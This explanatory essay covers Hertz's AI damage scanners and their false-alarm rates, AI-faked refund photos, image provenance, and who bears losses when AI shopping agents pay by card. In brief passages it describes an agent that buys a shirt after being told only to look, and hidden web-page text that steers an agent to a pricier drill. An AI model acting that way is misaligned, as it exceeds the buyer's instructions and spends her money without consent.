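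Serve's forecast was the furthest off. The company had expected a fleet of 2,000 robots to bring in $60 million to $80 million a year. It built the fleet, and the robots could cross Los Angeles, but keeping them busy proved harder than building them. In August 2026, Serve cut its revenue forecast for the year from $26 million to between $9 million and $10 million. CFi.CN reports that Uber, its main customer, had sold its entire stake after the two companies disagreed about how to use the robots. Serve attributes the fall to changes in that partnership rather than to weak demand.

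Delivery vehicles and drones are improving quickly, though often a year or so behind schedule, and supervising them will probably get much cheaper as each operator handles more machines. The trip from the kerb to the door has changed far less. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, thinks humanoids need another decade before they can do household work well. That may be too pessimistic given how fast AI is moving, but even a robot that can climb stairs will have to cost less per delivery than a courier, who can deliver to a fourth-floor flat in two minutes.

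Buildings could also change to suit the robots. If the lobby had a locker that opened with a code, the robot wouldn't need to use the lift or the corridor, and the customer could collect her groceries when she liked, though she would still have to carry them upstairs.

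## Proving the condition of goods with photographs and scanners

A delivery robot can record when someone unlocked its lid, but if the eggs inside are broken, the customer has to tell the shop. She usually sends a photo, and an employee or a program uses it to decide whether to refund her. The car rental company Hertz instead photographs its own cars to decide whether customers owe it money. In both cases, the side that supplies the picture gains if the other side believes it.

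### Hertz's camera gates

Hertz introduced camera gates made by UVeye at Atlanta's airport in autumn 2024 and was using them at ten US airports by late August 2025. Each car passes through a gate when the customer drives off and again on return, and the cameras take thousands of high-resolution images from all angles, according to The Star's *AI is making sure you pay for that ding* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article.

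The pickup images serve as a condition report. When the car comes back, software compares them with the return images and flags any differences. An old scratch should appear in both sets and so not be flagged, while a dent that appears only in the return images counts as new. The system then sends the customer a damage report and a bill, and a web app shows the same part of the car before and after the rental.

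Hertz holds customers responsible for any damage during the rental, so it only needs to find out when a dent appeared, not who caused it. Two dated scans are good evidence of that if both are accurate. If dirt hides an old dent at pickup and rain then washes the car, the software may report the dent as new.

What counts as damage depends on the contract. *How to Stop Hertz’s AI Rental Car Damage Scanners From Screwing You* (Ismail, 2025) reports that Hertz's US website gave examples of damage, such as a dent more than one inch across, but described them as "illustrative only". Hertz's Australian definition sets the limit at 20 mm. A 22 mm dent would therefore be chargeable in Australia but fall below the American example.

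### Three bills from Atlanta

*This Is What Happens When Hertz’s AI Scanner Finds Damage* (Ismail, 2025) describes the first documented complaint, from a customer called Patrick. More complaints followed that summer.

| Renter | What the scan flagged | Bill | Discount for quick payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick | A one-inch scuff on a wheel | $440, including $190 in fees | $52 within two days, or $32.50 within a week | He hadn't paid when the article appeared |
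| Kelly Rogers | A dent in a front door | $195, including $115 in fees | $65 within a day | Hertz reviewed the charge and upheld it |
| Adam Foley | Two small dents, on the roof and bonnet | $350 or $190, depending on the account | $65 the same day | Hertz upheld the charge, then waived it |

Patrick's wheel did have a scuff, and he complained mainly about the price and how hard it was to ask about it. Rogers, however, disputed that there was any damage. She and her husband had checked the minivan on return and seen nothing, and they said a Hertz employee had also inspected it without flagging anything. Rogers thought the dent in the picture "could have been a shadow".

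The total Hertz charged Foley is uncertain. CBS News' *Behind the controversial AI tech used to inspect rental vehicles for damages* gives it as $350, which adds up if Hertz charged $80 for each dent and $190 for processing. In the LinkedIn post that made his case public, Foley mentioned only the $190.

The fees are hard to justify from what Hertz has disclosed. Hertz described Patrick's $125 processing fee as the cost of detecting and estimating the damage, which the gate does in seconds. The gates cost money too, but Hertz didn't answer when Ismail asked whether fees were higher at locations that had them.

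### Reaching a person

In summer 2025, employees reviewed a damage report only if the customer objected after receiving the bill. Customers objected through a chatbot, which could flag a case for later review but couldn't connect them to an employee. Patrick emailed instead and learned that a reply could take up to ten days. By then both discounts would have expired, so a customer who waited and lost would have to pay the full amount.

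Hertz gave its fullest defence in a statement to The Autopian for *Customers Are Outraged With Hertz AI Scanners*. It said that customers could still phone, email or speak to staff at the rental location, and that employees reviewed every image a customer flagged in the chat before the chatbot passed on their decision. It also said it was working on adding live agents to the app. Hertz's account and Foley's complaint that the chat never let him through to a human can both be true, because an employee can reject an appeal without speaking to the customer.

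Hertz also argued that manual inspections had been "subjective and inconsistent", and that scans protect customers from paying for existing damage. That protection is useful, because an employee who misses a dent at one return may blame the next customer for it. But customers need to be able to see the pickup images. When a CBS News crew rented a car from Hertz in Phoenix, nobody told them about the scanner, and counter staff couldn't show them the "before" pictures.

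Politicians took up the complaints in August 2025. A subcommittee chair at the House Oversight Committee (2025) asked Hertz for a briefing, partly because federal employees rent its cars, and noted that Hertz was apparently the only US rental company to bill for damage without human review. Senator Blumenthal (2025) asked how often the scanners and the employees were right, how many customers had appealed, and what minimum accuracy Hertz had been willing to accept. Hertz doesn't appear to have published any answers.

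In April 2026, a congressional candidate called on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate. An FTC spokesman replied that the agency doesn't disclose whether investigations exist, according to Auto Rental News' *Why Is JFK's Grandson Interested In Your Rental Fleets?* (2026). The rental industry held its first open discussion of AI damage scans at a trade show that May (Romjue, *AI Can Supply The Damage Data, But Operators Must Apply The Judgments*, 2026). Hertz waived Foley's charge after national news coverage, but it doesn't seem to have announced that employees will check every bill before sending it.

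Hertz's European damage policy promises customers evidence seven days before any charge and lets them take a dispute to the collections department and then to customer relations. Sixt, a rival that also uses scanners, says a trained employee must confirm that damage is new before the company makes a claim. According to Supercar Blondie's *More rental car companies are joining Hertz in adopting AI damage scanners*, Sixt still billed two renters for damage it had recorded before they left the lot, because of a mix-up over photo times. It dropped the charges when they pointed this out.

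### False alarms

A scanner can be very accurate and still send a lot of wrong bills, because most rental cars come back undamaged. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 cars return and 3% of them have new damage. The scanner catches 95% of the damaged cars and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New damage | 28.5 | 1.5 | 30 |
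| No new damage | 19.4 | 950.6 | 970 |
| All cars | 47.9 | 952.1 | 1,000 |

The scanner flags about 48 cars, about 19 of them wrongly. If each flag leads to a bill, 40% of the people billed did nothing wrong, even though the scanner classified 98% of the cars correctly.

A single accuracy figure is therefore almost useless. UVeye claims 96% accuracy without explaining how it calculated the number, according to Carscoops' *This Michigan Dealer Group Will Scan Your Car For Free With AI* (2026). If 96% were the share of cars judged correctly, a broken scanner that never flagged anything would score higher in this example, at 97%. UVeye may well have measured something more demanding, such as the share of individual dents found.

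Hertz says that more than 97% of over 675,000 scanned rentals showed no billable damage, which means the system found billable damage on fewer than about 20,000. That limits the number of false alarms, but the figure would be the same whether nearly every bill was right or half were wrong. In April 2026, Carscoops noted that there was still no breakdown of false alarms, and no data showing that Hertz was systematically charging for damage people can't see. UVeye advertises that its gates detect five times more damage than manual checks, but false alarms would raise that number too.

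Having an employee check the flags before billing would cost about six cents per car. At three minutes per flag, the 48 flags from 1,000 cars would take about two and a half hours, at $25 an hour. If the employee threw out nine in ten of the false alarms, only two would remain. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because the employee would be looking at the same pictures and could be misled by the same shadows. Hertz's reviewer upheld the charge against Rogers from pictures, after an employee who saw the door in person had reportedly found no damage.

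The same scanner would do much better on older cars. If 300 of the 1,000 cars had damage, it would flag about 299, and only 14 of those flags would be false. This is one reason to expect fewer problems when dealers scan trade-ins. LaFontaine, a group with 43 dealerships in Michigan, opened its first UVeye lane in September 2026 and offers any driver a free scan. Drivers can review the pictures with an employee while the car is still there. UVeye says its findings should assist a qualified technician rather than replace one, although its marketing chief told the New York Times in 2025 that the technology "removes the need for manual walkarounds".

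### How well machines grade goods

Independent tests of machine grading are scarce. Ismail (2025), in *AI Rental Scanner Unfairly Charging You With Damage?*, tried a phone scanner from Ravin, a company that works mainly with insurers and dealers. It missed two obvious chips on his car and reported a reflection in the bonnet as minor damage. The test covered only one car, which was dirty, and newer grading models are probably better. But Ravin's chief executive, Eliron Ekstein, told him that results can vary dramatically with the time, the angle and the person taking the picture. Such variation is much less of a problem at a fixed gate with its own lights than when a customer photographs a parcel at home.

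Fruit is easier to inspect because a packing line can photograph every piece under the same light. In a 2011 study, Unay, Gosselin and colleagues used visible and near-infrared images to sort two-coloured apples into sound and defective with up to 93.5% accuracy. Current systems should be more accurate, but a packing house can tolerate more errors than a rental company. A wrongly rejected apple is made into juice, which costs the grower a few cents, and no customer has to dispute the decision.

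Companies also sell automatic grading for second-hand phones and clothes, but they seldom publish error rates that an outsider could check. Useful error rates would count missed defects and false alarms separately, and would be measured on goods that were not used to train the software. Companies would also need to state who decided the correct grade, because two experienced people often disagree about whether a jacket is in "good" or "very good" condition, and no grader can match both when they do.

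### Refund claims with invented damage

Online shops often refund cheap goods based on a photo, because collecting a broken $15 mug would cost more than it's worth. Faking a crack in the mug used to take some skill with editing software, but now anyone can use an image model to add one.

Nobody seems to know how common faked damage photos are. Forter, which sells fraud detection to retailers, told Wired in December 2025 that the use of AI-doctored images in refund claims had grown by more than 15% since the start of the year. Without a starting level, that figure doesn't show how many claims used such images. The National Retail Federation, an American trade group, and the returns company Happy Returns put fraud at 9% of all returns in 2025, but that figure is based on retailers' estimates and covers every kind of fraud, including returns of worn clothes and stolen goods. No retailer appears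 to have published the share of its customers' damage photos that were fake in 2025 or 2026.

In November 2025, a customer in China sought a refund worth less than $30 from Gao Jing, who sells live crabs online. The customer said most of the order had arrived dead and sent pictures and videos. According to Wired, Gao's family had farmed crabs for over 30 years, and she had never seen dead ones with their legs pointing up. The number of male crabs also changed from one video to the next, and one crab had nine legs. The police concluded that the videos were fabricated and detained the buyer for eight days.

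Gao caught the fraud because she was an expert on crabs and the image model had made mistakes in depicting them. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and an employee who handles hundreds of claims a day for a large shop won't check each photo that closely. Software that detects AI images can help, but it has the same problem as Hertz's gates. If only 3% of claims are fake, a detector with the error rates in the example above would accuse two honest customers for every three fraudsters it caught.

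Sellers and hosts can also fake damage. In 2025, an Airbnb host in New York claimed more than £12,000 from a London student, partly for a cracked coffee table. She noticed that the crack looked different in two of the host's photos. Airbnb first told her to pay £5,314, then accepted her appeal after the Guardian asked about the case.

### What a genuine picture leaves open

Even a photo that nobody has altered answers only part of the question in most disputes.

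| Question | What an ordinary photo shows | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which item is this? | One that looks like it | A serial number or tag in the same picture |
| When was it in this state? | Only the time recorded by the device, which the owner can change | A timestamp from a trusted service, and a code issued for that claim |
| Who caused the damage? | Usually nothing | A condition report at each handover |
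| Is anything wrong inside? | Only what reaches the surface | A test, or readings from the item itself |

It is harder for a retailer than for Hertz to show when damage happened. Hertz scans a rental car on the way out and on the way back in, so any new damage must have happened between the two scans. A vase usually has only one picture, which the buyer takes after it arrives, and that picture would look the same whether she dropped the vase in the kitchen or the courier dropped it on the stairs. The shop could photograph each vase before packing it, but that would only show that it left the shop intact. To tell whether the vase broke before or after the courier handed it over, someone would also have to photograph it at the door, with the box open.

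Photographs don't show some defects, such as the smell of smoke in a used sofa or a failing compressor in a fridge. Software can read some hidden faults directly, since many phones show how much capacity their battery has lost and modern cars store fault codes. A seller's agent could therefore supply a phone's battery reading with its serial number, and a buyer would learn more from these than from ten photos of the screen. The agent couldn't get a similar reading for the smell of a sofa.

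### Making pictures harder to fake

The most ambitious technical remedy is signed provenance. C2PA, a standard from a coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft, lets a camera attach a record to each picture. The record contains a digital fingerprint of the image and details such as the time, which the camera signs with a secret key stored in the device. If someone later paints a crack on the mug, the image no longer matches the signed fingerprint. Editing software can add its own signed entry describing the change. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach such records to photos from their built-in camera.

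A valid signature is good evidence that the file hasn't changed since a particular kind of device signed it, but it doesn't establish that the scene was real. A fraudster can display a fake picture on a good screen and photograph the screen, or break the mug and photograph it. The signing device can also have a flaw. In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III camera would sign an image it hadn't taken, and Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates. Many websites also strip the record from uploaded photos, and older phones never create one, so a shop that rejected every unsigned picture would turn away a lot of honest customers.

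Taking the photo inside a trusted app closes some of these gaps. The shop's app opens the camera, blocks pictures from the phone's gallery, and sends the image straight to the shop's server, which records the time. It can also prompt the customer to turn the mug or film it from two sides, which is harder to fake than a single still. This proves that the picture arrived through the app during the claim, provided nobody has tampered with the phone to feed the app a false camera image. It doesn't show whether the customer cracked the mug a minute earlier. Renters can protect themselves with similar tools by scanning the car before they drive away, but Hertz would still decide whether to accept the result.

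Serial numbers and tags guard against a different fraud, in which the customer photographs or returns somebody else's broken phone. The shop records the number when it packs the phone and checks it against the claim. A printed label can be moved from one phone to another, so a number read from the phone's software is better. Crabs, eggs and most mugs have no number to check.

The shop can also ask for the item back and inspect it. An employee can learn more by handling the vase, testing the phone or smelling the sofa than by looking at a picture. In the United States, section 2-515 of the Uniform Commercial Code gives each side a right to inspect and test goods in dispute, even when the other side has them. But an inspection doesn't always show when the damage happened, and some people send back an empty box or a different item.

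Cost is the main reason shops don't demand every item back. Suppose that a mug costs the shop $15, that collecting and checking a returned one costs $10, and that a broken mug is worth nothing. If every fraudster gives up when asked to return the mug, the shop saves $15 on each fake claim and spends $10 on each honest one. Demanding every mug back then saves money only if more than 40% of claims are fake. For a $1,000 phone with the same $10 cost, the threshold drops to about 1%. For mugs, it makes more sense to ask for a random sample back, and to ask customers who claim often for more of theirs.

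Appealing to a human helps with obvious errors, such as Sixt's photos with the wrong times. The value of an appeal depends on what the reviewer can see beyond the original evidence, and on whether the reviewer works for the side that gets the money. A Hertz customer who loses an appeal can still dispute the charge with the card issuer, but by then someone else may be renting the car, and the same door may have a new scratch. The best time to appeal is in the return lane. If a screen showed the gate's result before the customer left, an employee could check the dent by hand with them.

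## Paying through an agent, and who bears the loss

When a cardholder disputes a payment, the card issuer may reverse it. This reversal, called a chargeback, is the main protection for someone whose AI agent pays a shop by card. It works well when a parcel never arrives, since it hardly matters then who placed the order, but badly when the agent orders the wrong thing and the shop delivers it as ordered.

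### A purchase under AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. AP2 defines the mandates, or signed records, that the parties exchange before a card payment goes through, but it doesn't move any money itself. In April 2026, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for standards that replace passwords. That month Google also released the current version, 0.2, which lets an agent buy while the buyer is away.

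Suppose a buyer owns 18-volt batteries and tells her agent to find a cordless drill kit that fits them, for no more than $320. The agent finds one for $300. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase takes six steps.

1. The agent turns her instructions into two "open" mandates, one limiting what it may buy and the other what it may pay.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no AI model behind it, shows her both mandates, and she signs them. They contain a key that identifies her agent, so no other agent can use them.
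3. The agent fills a basket at the shop. The shop sends back the final checkout, with the items and the price, and signs it.
4. The agent creates two "closed" mandates for this purchase alone. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the shop's checkout, and the agent signs them with its own key.
5. The company that holds her card details, and the card network where one is involved, compare the payment mandate with her limits. If it passes, they release a payment credential, such as a substitute card number.
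6. The agent gives the shop the checkout mandate and the credential. The shop confirms that the fingerprint matches the checkout it signed and that the basket is within her limits. Its payment processor takes the $300, and both return signed receipts.

If the buyer is at her phone when the basket is ready, she can sign the closed mandates herself. According to AP2, an ordinary online checkout could often do the same job in that case.

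The fingerprint links the records, so if the shop later altered its copy to show a cheaper drill, the fingerprint would no longer match. According to UCP, Google's wider standard for shopping agents, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the money.

The card network gets less information than the shop, only the payment details and the fingerprint. It can use the fingerprint to check whether a basket somebody produces is the right one, but not to find out that the basket held a drill. In a dispute, someone therefore has to fetch the checkout mandate from the shop or the agent. AP2 says that automatic retrieval would be very useful, but leaves it for a later version. It also doesn't cover how to decide disputes.

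AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code has to check every mandate. But one safeguard still relies on the agent to follow a rule: it must not reuse the open mandates unless it has a signed rejection of its first attempt. If it broke this rule and ordered a drill from each of two shops, neither shop would know about the other order. The company that holds the buyer's card details could notice, but only if both payments went through it.

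Code must also be able to test her limits. It can check for "18 volts" if the shop lists voltage as a separate field, but it can't check for "a good drill". No limit covers what happens after checkout, so every signature in the chain will still be valid even if the courier delivers an empty box.

Few shops can produce these records yet. AP2 mandates are an optional extension to UCP and work only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining UCP* that only 26 sites had adopted UCP by September.

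### OpenAI's second attempt

OpenAI introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT for selected merchants in September 2025 and shelved it about six months later. In June 2026 it announced a deal with Visa. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* says the deal leaves Visa to handle trust, fraud and disputes, which OpenAI had struggled with.

OpenAI released Dots in September. They are personal agents that can browse, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November, at first only for Dots belonging to American customers on the expensive Pro plan. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, Fortune reported.

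Pogorelec (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that the card network issues a substitute card number once the user approves a purchase in the wallet, so neither the agent nor the shop gets the real one. The approval also creates a record of what the user authorised, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). A shop's fraud filter may still reject the payment because it looks automated.

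A purchase through a connected shop account can leave much weaker evidence. If the agent uses a card the shop already has on file, the shop may see only an ordinary order from a regular customer. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, but nothing links the three records.

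The shop may also object to the customer using an agent. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from logging in to customers' Amazon accounts, even though the customers had asked it to. The order is preliminary, and by June the case had gone to an appeals court, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

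Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchasing over time. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button". But approval can also prevent mistaken purchases, and would have kept the man in Project Deal from getting a second snowboard. However, it weakens the buyer's case in a later dispute, because it is hard for her to argue that she didn't want what was in the basket once she has looked at it and scanned her face.

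### What the card companies promise

Visa has gone furthest in writing agents into its rules. Since April 2026, its public rulebook has required an identity check and a special token for purchases made by agents, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons. Mastercard's public processing rules don't mention agents, so lawyers have to reason from older rules about stored cards.

Mastercard has focused on evidence. In March it introduced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). It links the buyer's identity and instructions to the outcome of the transaction in one tamper-resistant record that everyone can consult in a dispute (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*). The FIDO Alliance (2026) is drawing on both Verifiable Intent and AP2 to write common standards.

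In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express says it will protect US credit card customers when a registered agent departs from a purchase intent that the customer approved and the agent sent to American Express. The customer must first try to return the goods. American Express would then cover the full price and reasonable extra charges, but it may refuse claims that depend on words such as "best" or "really nice". Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* said in November that American Express already offers this protection, but the company's own page describes it as something it will offer.

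By contrast, Link, a wallet from the payment processor Stripe, holds the user responsible even when the agent picks a different product, shop or option than she intended. Link may refund a charge that was duplicated, fraudulent or made without her fingerprint or face scan. It pays at most $500 per transaction, and she has to claim within 120 days.

| Scheme | Evidence of what the buyer wanted | Who covers the agent's mistake |
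|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Limits or a final basket that she signed | AP2 doesn't decide |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Her approval of the items, total and card | Nobody in particular; existing card protections apply |
| Visa | An identity check and a token | Ordinary dispute rules |
| Mastercard | A record of her identity and instructions | Ordinary dispute rules |
| American Express | A purchase intent that she approved | American Express, once the protection starts |
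| Link | Her approval of a spending request | The buyer |

### How a chargeback moves the money

When the buyer pays $300 with a credit card, her bank pays the shop's bank, which pays the shop, and she owes her bank $300. If she disputes the purchase, her bank usually credits her while it investigates. Under the card network's rules, her bank can then claim the money back from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop along with a fee. The shop can contest this with evidence such as proof of delivery, and if the two banks can't agree, the network decides. If the shop has disappeared, its bank bears the loss.

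American law determines what the buyer's bank owes her, and the card network's rules determine whether the bank can recover that money from the shop. If the bank has to refund her but has no grounds for a chargeback, it bears the cost of the drill.

Regulation Z, the federal rule for credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It also lets her dispute a charge for goods she didn't accept or the shop didn't deliver as agreed. She has to write to her bank within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and she needn't pay the disputed amount while the bank investigates.

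Regulation E, the equivalent for debit cards, also limits her liability for unauthorised payments, although the limit rises if she is slow to report a lost card. It gives her no claim for missing or faulty goods, so for those she depends on the card network's chargeback rules, which give rights to her bank and not directly to her. The money has also already left her account, but if the bank needs more than ten business days to investigate a payment she says she didn't authorise, it generally has to credit her in the meantime.

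### Four ways to lose $300

| What went wrong | Who pays first | Who usually pays in the end |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ordered a 12-volt kit | The buyer | The buyer, minus whatever the shop refunds |
| The agent bought a drill when she had told it only to look | Her bank, if it credits her during the investigation | Probably the buyer, but this is unsettled |
| A fake shop deceived the agent | Her bank | The fake shop's bank |
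| The parcel came damaged or never came | Her bank | The shop, which may recover the money from the carrier |

In the first case, the agent misreads a listing and orders a kit that won't take her batteries. The shop sends that kit. Her bank treats the payment as authorised, and the shop has fulfilled the contract, so neither regulation helps her and a chargeback should fail. US law gives her no general right to return goods she bought online. If the shop accepts returns but charges 15% for restocking, and postage costs $20, she loses $65.

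She might ask the agent's provider for that $65. If she could prove she had told the agent "18 volts", she would have a reasonable argument that the agent was defective or the provider careless. But the provider's terms may disclaim such losses, no American court seems to have ruled on a shopping agent's bad choice, and few people will sue over $65.

The second case depends on what "unauthorised" means. Under Regulation Z, use of a credit card is unauthorised only if the person who used it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. A person has apparent authority if the cardholder's own conduct leads the shop to believe that person is authorised. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its fuel card for certain flights only, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for others. An appeals court held the company liable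 because it had given him the card and the fuel sellers had no reason to know about the restriction. An agent with a valid card token looks to a shop much as the pilot looked to the fuel sellers.

Regulation E is even stricter. Under its official commentary, if a consumer gives someone her card and that person exceeds their authority, she is fully liable until she tells the bank to stop the payments.

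Both rules refer to a "person", though, and an AI agent isn't one. A court could treat the agent as a tool, like a web browser, which would mean the buyer made the payment herself. It could treat the provider as the person who received access to the card, which would put the buyer in the same position as the company in *Towers*. Or it could decide that she authorised nobody to make this payment, which would limit her loss to $50 on a credit card. The first two readings seem more likely, and under both she would bear the loss. The third reading is weaker if she keeps the drill, because she has then benefited from the purchase.

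AP2 could prevent some of these purchases. If she had told the agent only to look, she would have signed no mandate, and a shop that required one would have refused the order. If she had signed a limit of $200, the shop and the network should have refused a $300 drill. If they let it through, she could tell from the records which of them had failed to check, and her case would be much stronger than one based on a chat log.

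In the third case, a fake shop persuades the agent to pay $300 and sends nothing. Because the order was never delivered, she can recover the money under Regulation Z if the agent used a credit card or, in most cases, through a chargeback if it used a debit card. If the fraudster also copies the card details and spends more, those later payments are unauthorised under both regulations. A substitute card number that works for only one shop would be of little use to the fraudster elsewhere.

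A genuine shop with a dishonest page is a harder case. Suppose hidden text on the page steers the agent from a $180 kit to a $300 one, which matches its listing and arrives on time. A regulator could well call the hidden text deceptive, but the card rules don't make clear whether tricking the agent counts as misrepresenting the goods to the buyer.

If an outsider planted the text, for instance in a customer review, neither the buyer nor the shop has done anything wrong. Visa executive Jack Forestell told Fortune (2026) that things might change when the consumer's intent and the merchant's processing were both right but "something happened in the middle". He said Visa was changing its tokens and collecting more data to prevent such problems. These measures don't establish who pays when prevention fails.

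In the last case the agent has worked as intended, and the buyer is in the same position as any other online shopper. If the parcel never comes, Regulation Z forbids her bank to reject her claim unless a reasonable investigation shows that the shop delivered it. If the drill arrives cracked and she refuses it, she can dispute the charge because she hasn't accepted the goods.

If she has accepted the goods, a complaint about quality no longer counts as a billing error. Regulation Z then lets her raise it against the bank only for the part of the price she hasn't paid off, and generally only if the purchase took place in her state or within 100 miles of her home. It is debatable where an online purchase takes place. The card networks' rules usually allow a chargeback for damaged goods without either limit, as long as she has tried to return them and has evidence of the damage.

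Using an agent adds one practical risk. Link warns that an agent may have given the shop a different email address from the one in the user's account. A delivery notice or a returns deadline could then go to an inbox the user never opens.

The difference between the two kinds of card also affects how to limit losses. A limit on each purchase still leaves the total uncapped, so ten mistakes of $300 cost $3,000. Kasbah's guests overspended in 1996 because no limit covered the total. Kiplinger suggests giving the agent a separate bank account with a small balance. This caps the total, but the buyer gives up Regulation Z's protection when goods don't arrive. A credit card with a low limit caps the total and keeps that protection.

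### Britain and the EU

A buyer in Britain or the EU loses much less when the agent picks the wrong model. Under the 14-day right to withdraw, she gets back the price and the standard delivery charge, and usually pays only the return postage. If that postage is $20, the mistake that cost the American buyer $65 would cost her $20. The same right covers a drill the agent bought without permission.

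British credit cards also offer stronger protection for faulty goods. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes the card company jointly liable with the seller for breach of contract or misrepresentation, if the item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The buyer can claim even if she has paid off her card and the seller is abroad. But the law requires a direct connection between her, the card company and the seller. If an agent's provider bought the drill with its own money and then charged her, that connection might be missing.

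Britain and the EU generally require two forms of identification for an online payment, and tie the approval to a particular amount and payee. ChatGPT Wallet's approval of each purchase fits these rules fairly well, but AP2's open mandates fit them badly, because a buyer who signs a $320 limit doesn't yet know which shop will be paid. There are exemptions, but it isn't settled whether they cover an agent that chooses the shop itself.

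### What a bank can see

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a panel at the November annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large American banks. Panellists discussed how a bank could check what a shopper had delegated to an agent. At present, the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A $300 charge for a drill looks the same to the bank whether the shopper wanted the drill, misread the basket or never asked for it.

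The card industry is trying to fill this gap. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a framework that would let shops, banks and networks look up what a consumer has authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Today they don't routinely exchange that information.

Giving a bank the full conversation behind a purchase can expose private information, since a conversation about a drill may also mention the buyer's divorce or her health. AP2 deals with this by letting the agent disclose only the limits that matter to the payment. The bank could then learn that she allowed one purchase of up to $320 this week, but nothing else from the conversation. The opposite problem, also raised at the conference, is that a shopping task can give the agent access to more of a bank account than the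 purchase needs.

Regulators have so far done more to describe the problem than to solve it. According to PYMNTS's *Fed's Waller Says AI Shopping Changes What Banks Need to Authenticate* (2026), banks can no longer stop at proving that the person paying is allowed to. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) describes common ground in remarks made on 16 November by financial officials on opposite sides of the world. But no American regulator appears to have issued a rule on how Regulation E or Z applies when an agent exceeds its instructions.

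The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July, would generally require agents that act for users to log their actions in real time. It would also direct the national standards institute to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. Fortune points out that the bill doesn't expressly require records that connect the agent's provider, the shop and the payment service. The shirt dispute could therefore remain as it is now, with three accurate logs and no record connecting them.

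### Who should pay

No court can make the software pay (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026), so the loss has to fall on a person or a company. When goods are missing or broken, existing rules place most of the loss on the shop. The dispute is over who bears the loss for purchases that Wagman calls "authorized, delivered, and wrong".

The case for leaving those losses with the user is that she chose the agent, wrote the instruction and saved herself the shopping. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, told Kiplinger that banks already take this view. If somebody else always paid, she might write careless instructions, or change her mind about the drill and blame the agent. The case against is that she can't repair the model, and people are poor judges of their agents. Participants in Project Deal hardly noticed when they had a weaker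 agent. American Express's terms also show that a company can cover an agent's mistakes without encouraging careless instructions, if it pays only when the instruction was specific enough to check.

A New York enforcement attorney argued at the Clearing House conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The provider can improve the model and has both the instruction and a log of what the agent did. The law is moving slightly in this direction. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. A buyer would still have to prove the rest of her case.

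Providers could object that they would be insuring purchases they earn nothing from. OpenAI takes no cut of wallet transactions, according to Wagman. But the cost may be modest. If, to use invented figures, 2% of orders are wrong and each mistake costs $65 in fees and postage, covering them would cost $1.30 per order, which a provider could charge for openly. A provider that covered mistakes would also have a reason to avoid shops that don't accept returns. Users of a free open-source agent with no company behind it would have to bear their own losses.

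The argument for making the shop bear the loss is weaker. Shops do gain from the sale and could make their listings easier for software to read. But a shop that sent the 12-volt kit it was asked for had no way to know about the batteries, and making it pay anyway would give it a strong reason to block agents, as Amazon already does. The argument is stronger if the shop received a signed limit and ignored it, since a simple check would have prevented the loss.

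Banks are the easiest for the customer to deal with. They already handle disputes and can spread losses over millions of cardholders. Britain's section 75 makes card companies liable for sellers' failures, and credit cards have remained viable. But a British bank that pays under section 75 can usually pursue the seller, whereas the seller has done nothing wrong when an agent makes a mistake. A bank that can't see the customer's instruction also can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the customer changed their mind. American Express is better placed because it issues cards and runs its own network, so it can insist on seeing the customer's intent before it promises anything.

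Visa's own consultants accept that purchases without a person present need new liability rules. The writers of technical standards may not supply them because, as Wagman observes, every company involved would prefer that another bear the loss. She suggests assigning liability in advance, based on who could prevent the harm most cheaply, and cites the introduction of chip cards as an example. Card networks made whichever side hadn't adopted the chip pay for certain counterfeit fraud, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade.

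The networks could do the same with signed limits. If a buyer asked for an 18-volt drill and the agent wrote a mandate for any drill, the agent's provider would pay for the mistake. A shop or bank would pay if it failed to check a limit it had received. This is probably the most workable rule, since the records would be enough to decide most cases without anyone judging what the buyer meant. It wouldn't help a buyer who asked only for a good drill, and she would have to keep whatever the agent bought unless the shop took it back.

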